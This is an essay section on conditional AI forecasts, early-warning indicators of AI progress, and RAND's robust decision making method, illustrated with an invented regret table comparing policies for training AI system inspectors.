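
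### Forecasting and planning with surprises in mind

Conditional forecasts would be more useful if forecasters also said how likely the conditions are. Readers will find "an even chance by 2030 if nobody slows development" hard to use unless they know how likely a slowdown is. If the forecaster adds that a slowdown has a 40 percent chance of happening, and would reduce the chance of transformative AI by 2030 to 20 percent, readers can calculate the overall chance as 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20, or 38 percent. A reader who expects no slowdown can use 50 percent instead.

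Forecasts could also cover what kind of AI people will build. Panels could estimate the chance that the most capable model of 2030 will be on sale to the public, that it will still be strongest at work with checkable answers, or that it will use something other than a transformer. A judge could score each of these forecasts in 2030. They would test more than timing, though they would still miss anything that nobody has imagined.

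Certain measurements would give early warning of a change of course:

| What to watch | Position in late 2026 | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between companies' internal models and those they sell | Acceleration at Anthropic shows only with internal models | A widening gap would mean that AI serves its makers first |
| Results on work that needs judgement | METR's staff found no AI-designed test useful | Rapid improvement would favour a fast transformation |
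| The length of real tasks that AI completes at work | At OpenAI, growing far more slowly than forecast | Catching up with benchmarks would weaken the case for slow adoption |

Forecasters should decide in advance what result would change their minds. Otherwise, those who expect a rapid transformation and those who expect AI to be a normal technology can both find support in each new report.

Planners still have to act before the evidence is available. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a method for this, now known as robust decision making, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with several policies and use a computer to test each one in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best policy for it. They look for the futures in which a promising policy fails, revise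 the policy to handle them, and run the test again. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in almost every future, even if it is the best choice in few or none.

One way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future would have done. Suppose a government is deciding how many inspectors to train to examine AI systems. These invented scores run from 0 to 100, with the regret in brackets:

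| Policy | AI spreads slowly | AI advances rapidly | Companies keep their best AI to themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 90 (0) | 10 (80) | 40 (30) |
| Train a large staff now | 40 (50) | 90 (0) | 50 (20) |
| Train a small staff and expand it if warning signs appear | 75 (15) | 70 (20) | 70 (0) |

Regret can reach 80 with waiting and 50 with a large staff, but it never exceeds 20 with the adaptable policy. If the other two futures are equally likely, a large staff has a higher average score than the adaptable policy only when the chance of rapid progress is above 58 percent, and waiting does only when the chance of slow adoption is above 75 percent. Officials could therefore disagree a good deal about which future is most likely and still support the adaptable policy.

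Lempert and his colleagues applied the method to economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. Policies with fixed targets did badly in many of the futures the team tried. A policy that relaxed its pollution targets if meeting them became too expensive did much better.

The method shares a weakness with Kahn's scenarios. A computer can combine wars, prices and growth rates in thousands of ways, but it cannot include a discovery for which the model has no variable. An adaptable policy offers some protection, because a government with trained inspectors can send them to examine something nobody predicted. But the policy costs money even in years when nothing happens, and a finance ministry may cut the programme before it is needed.
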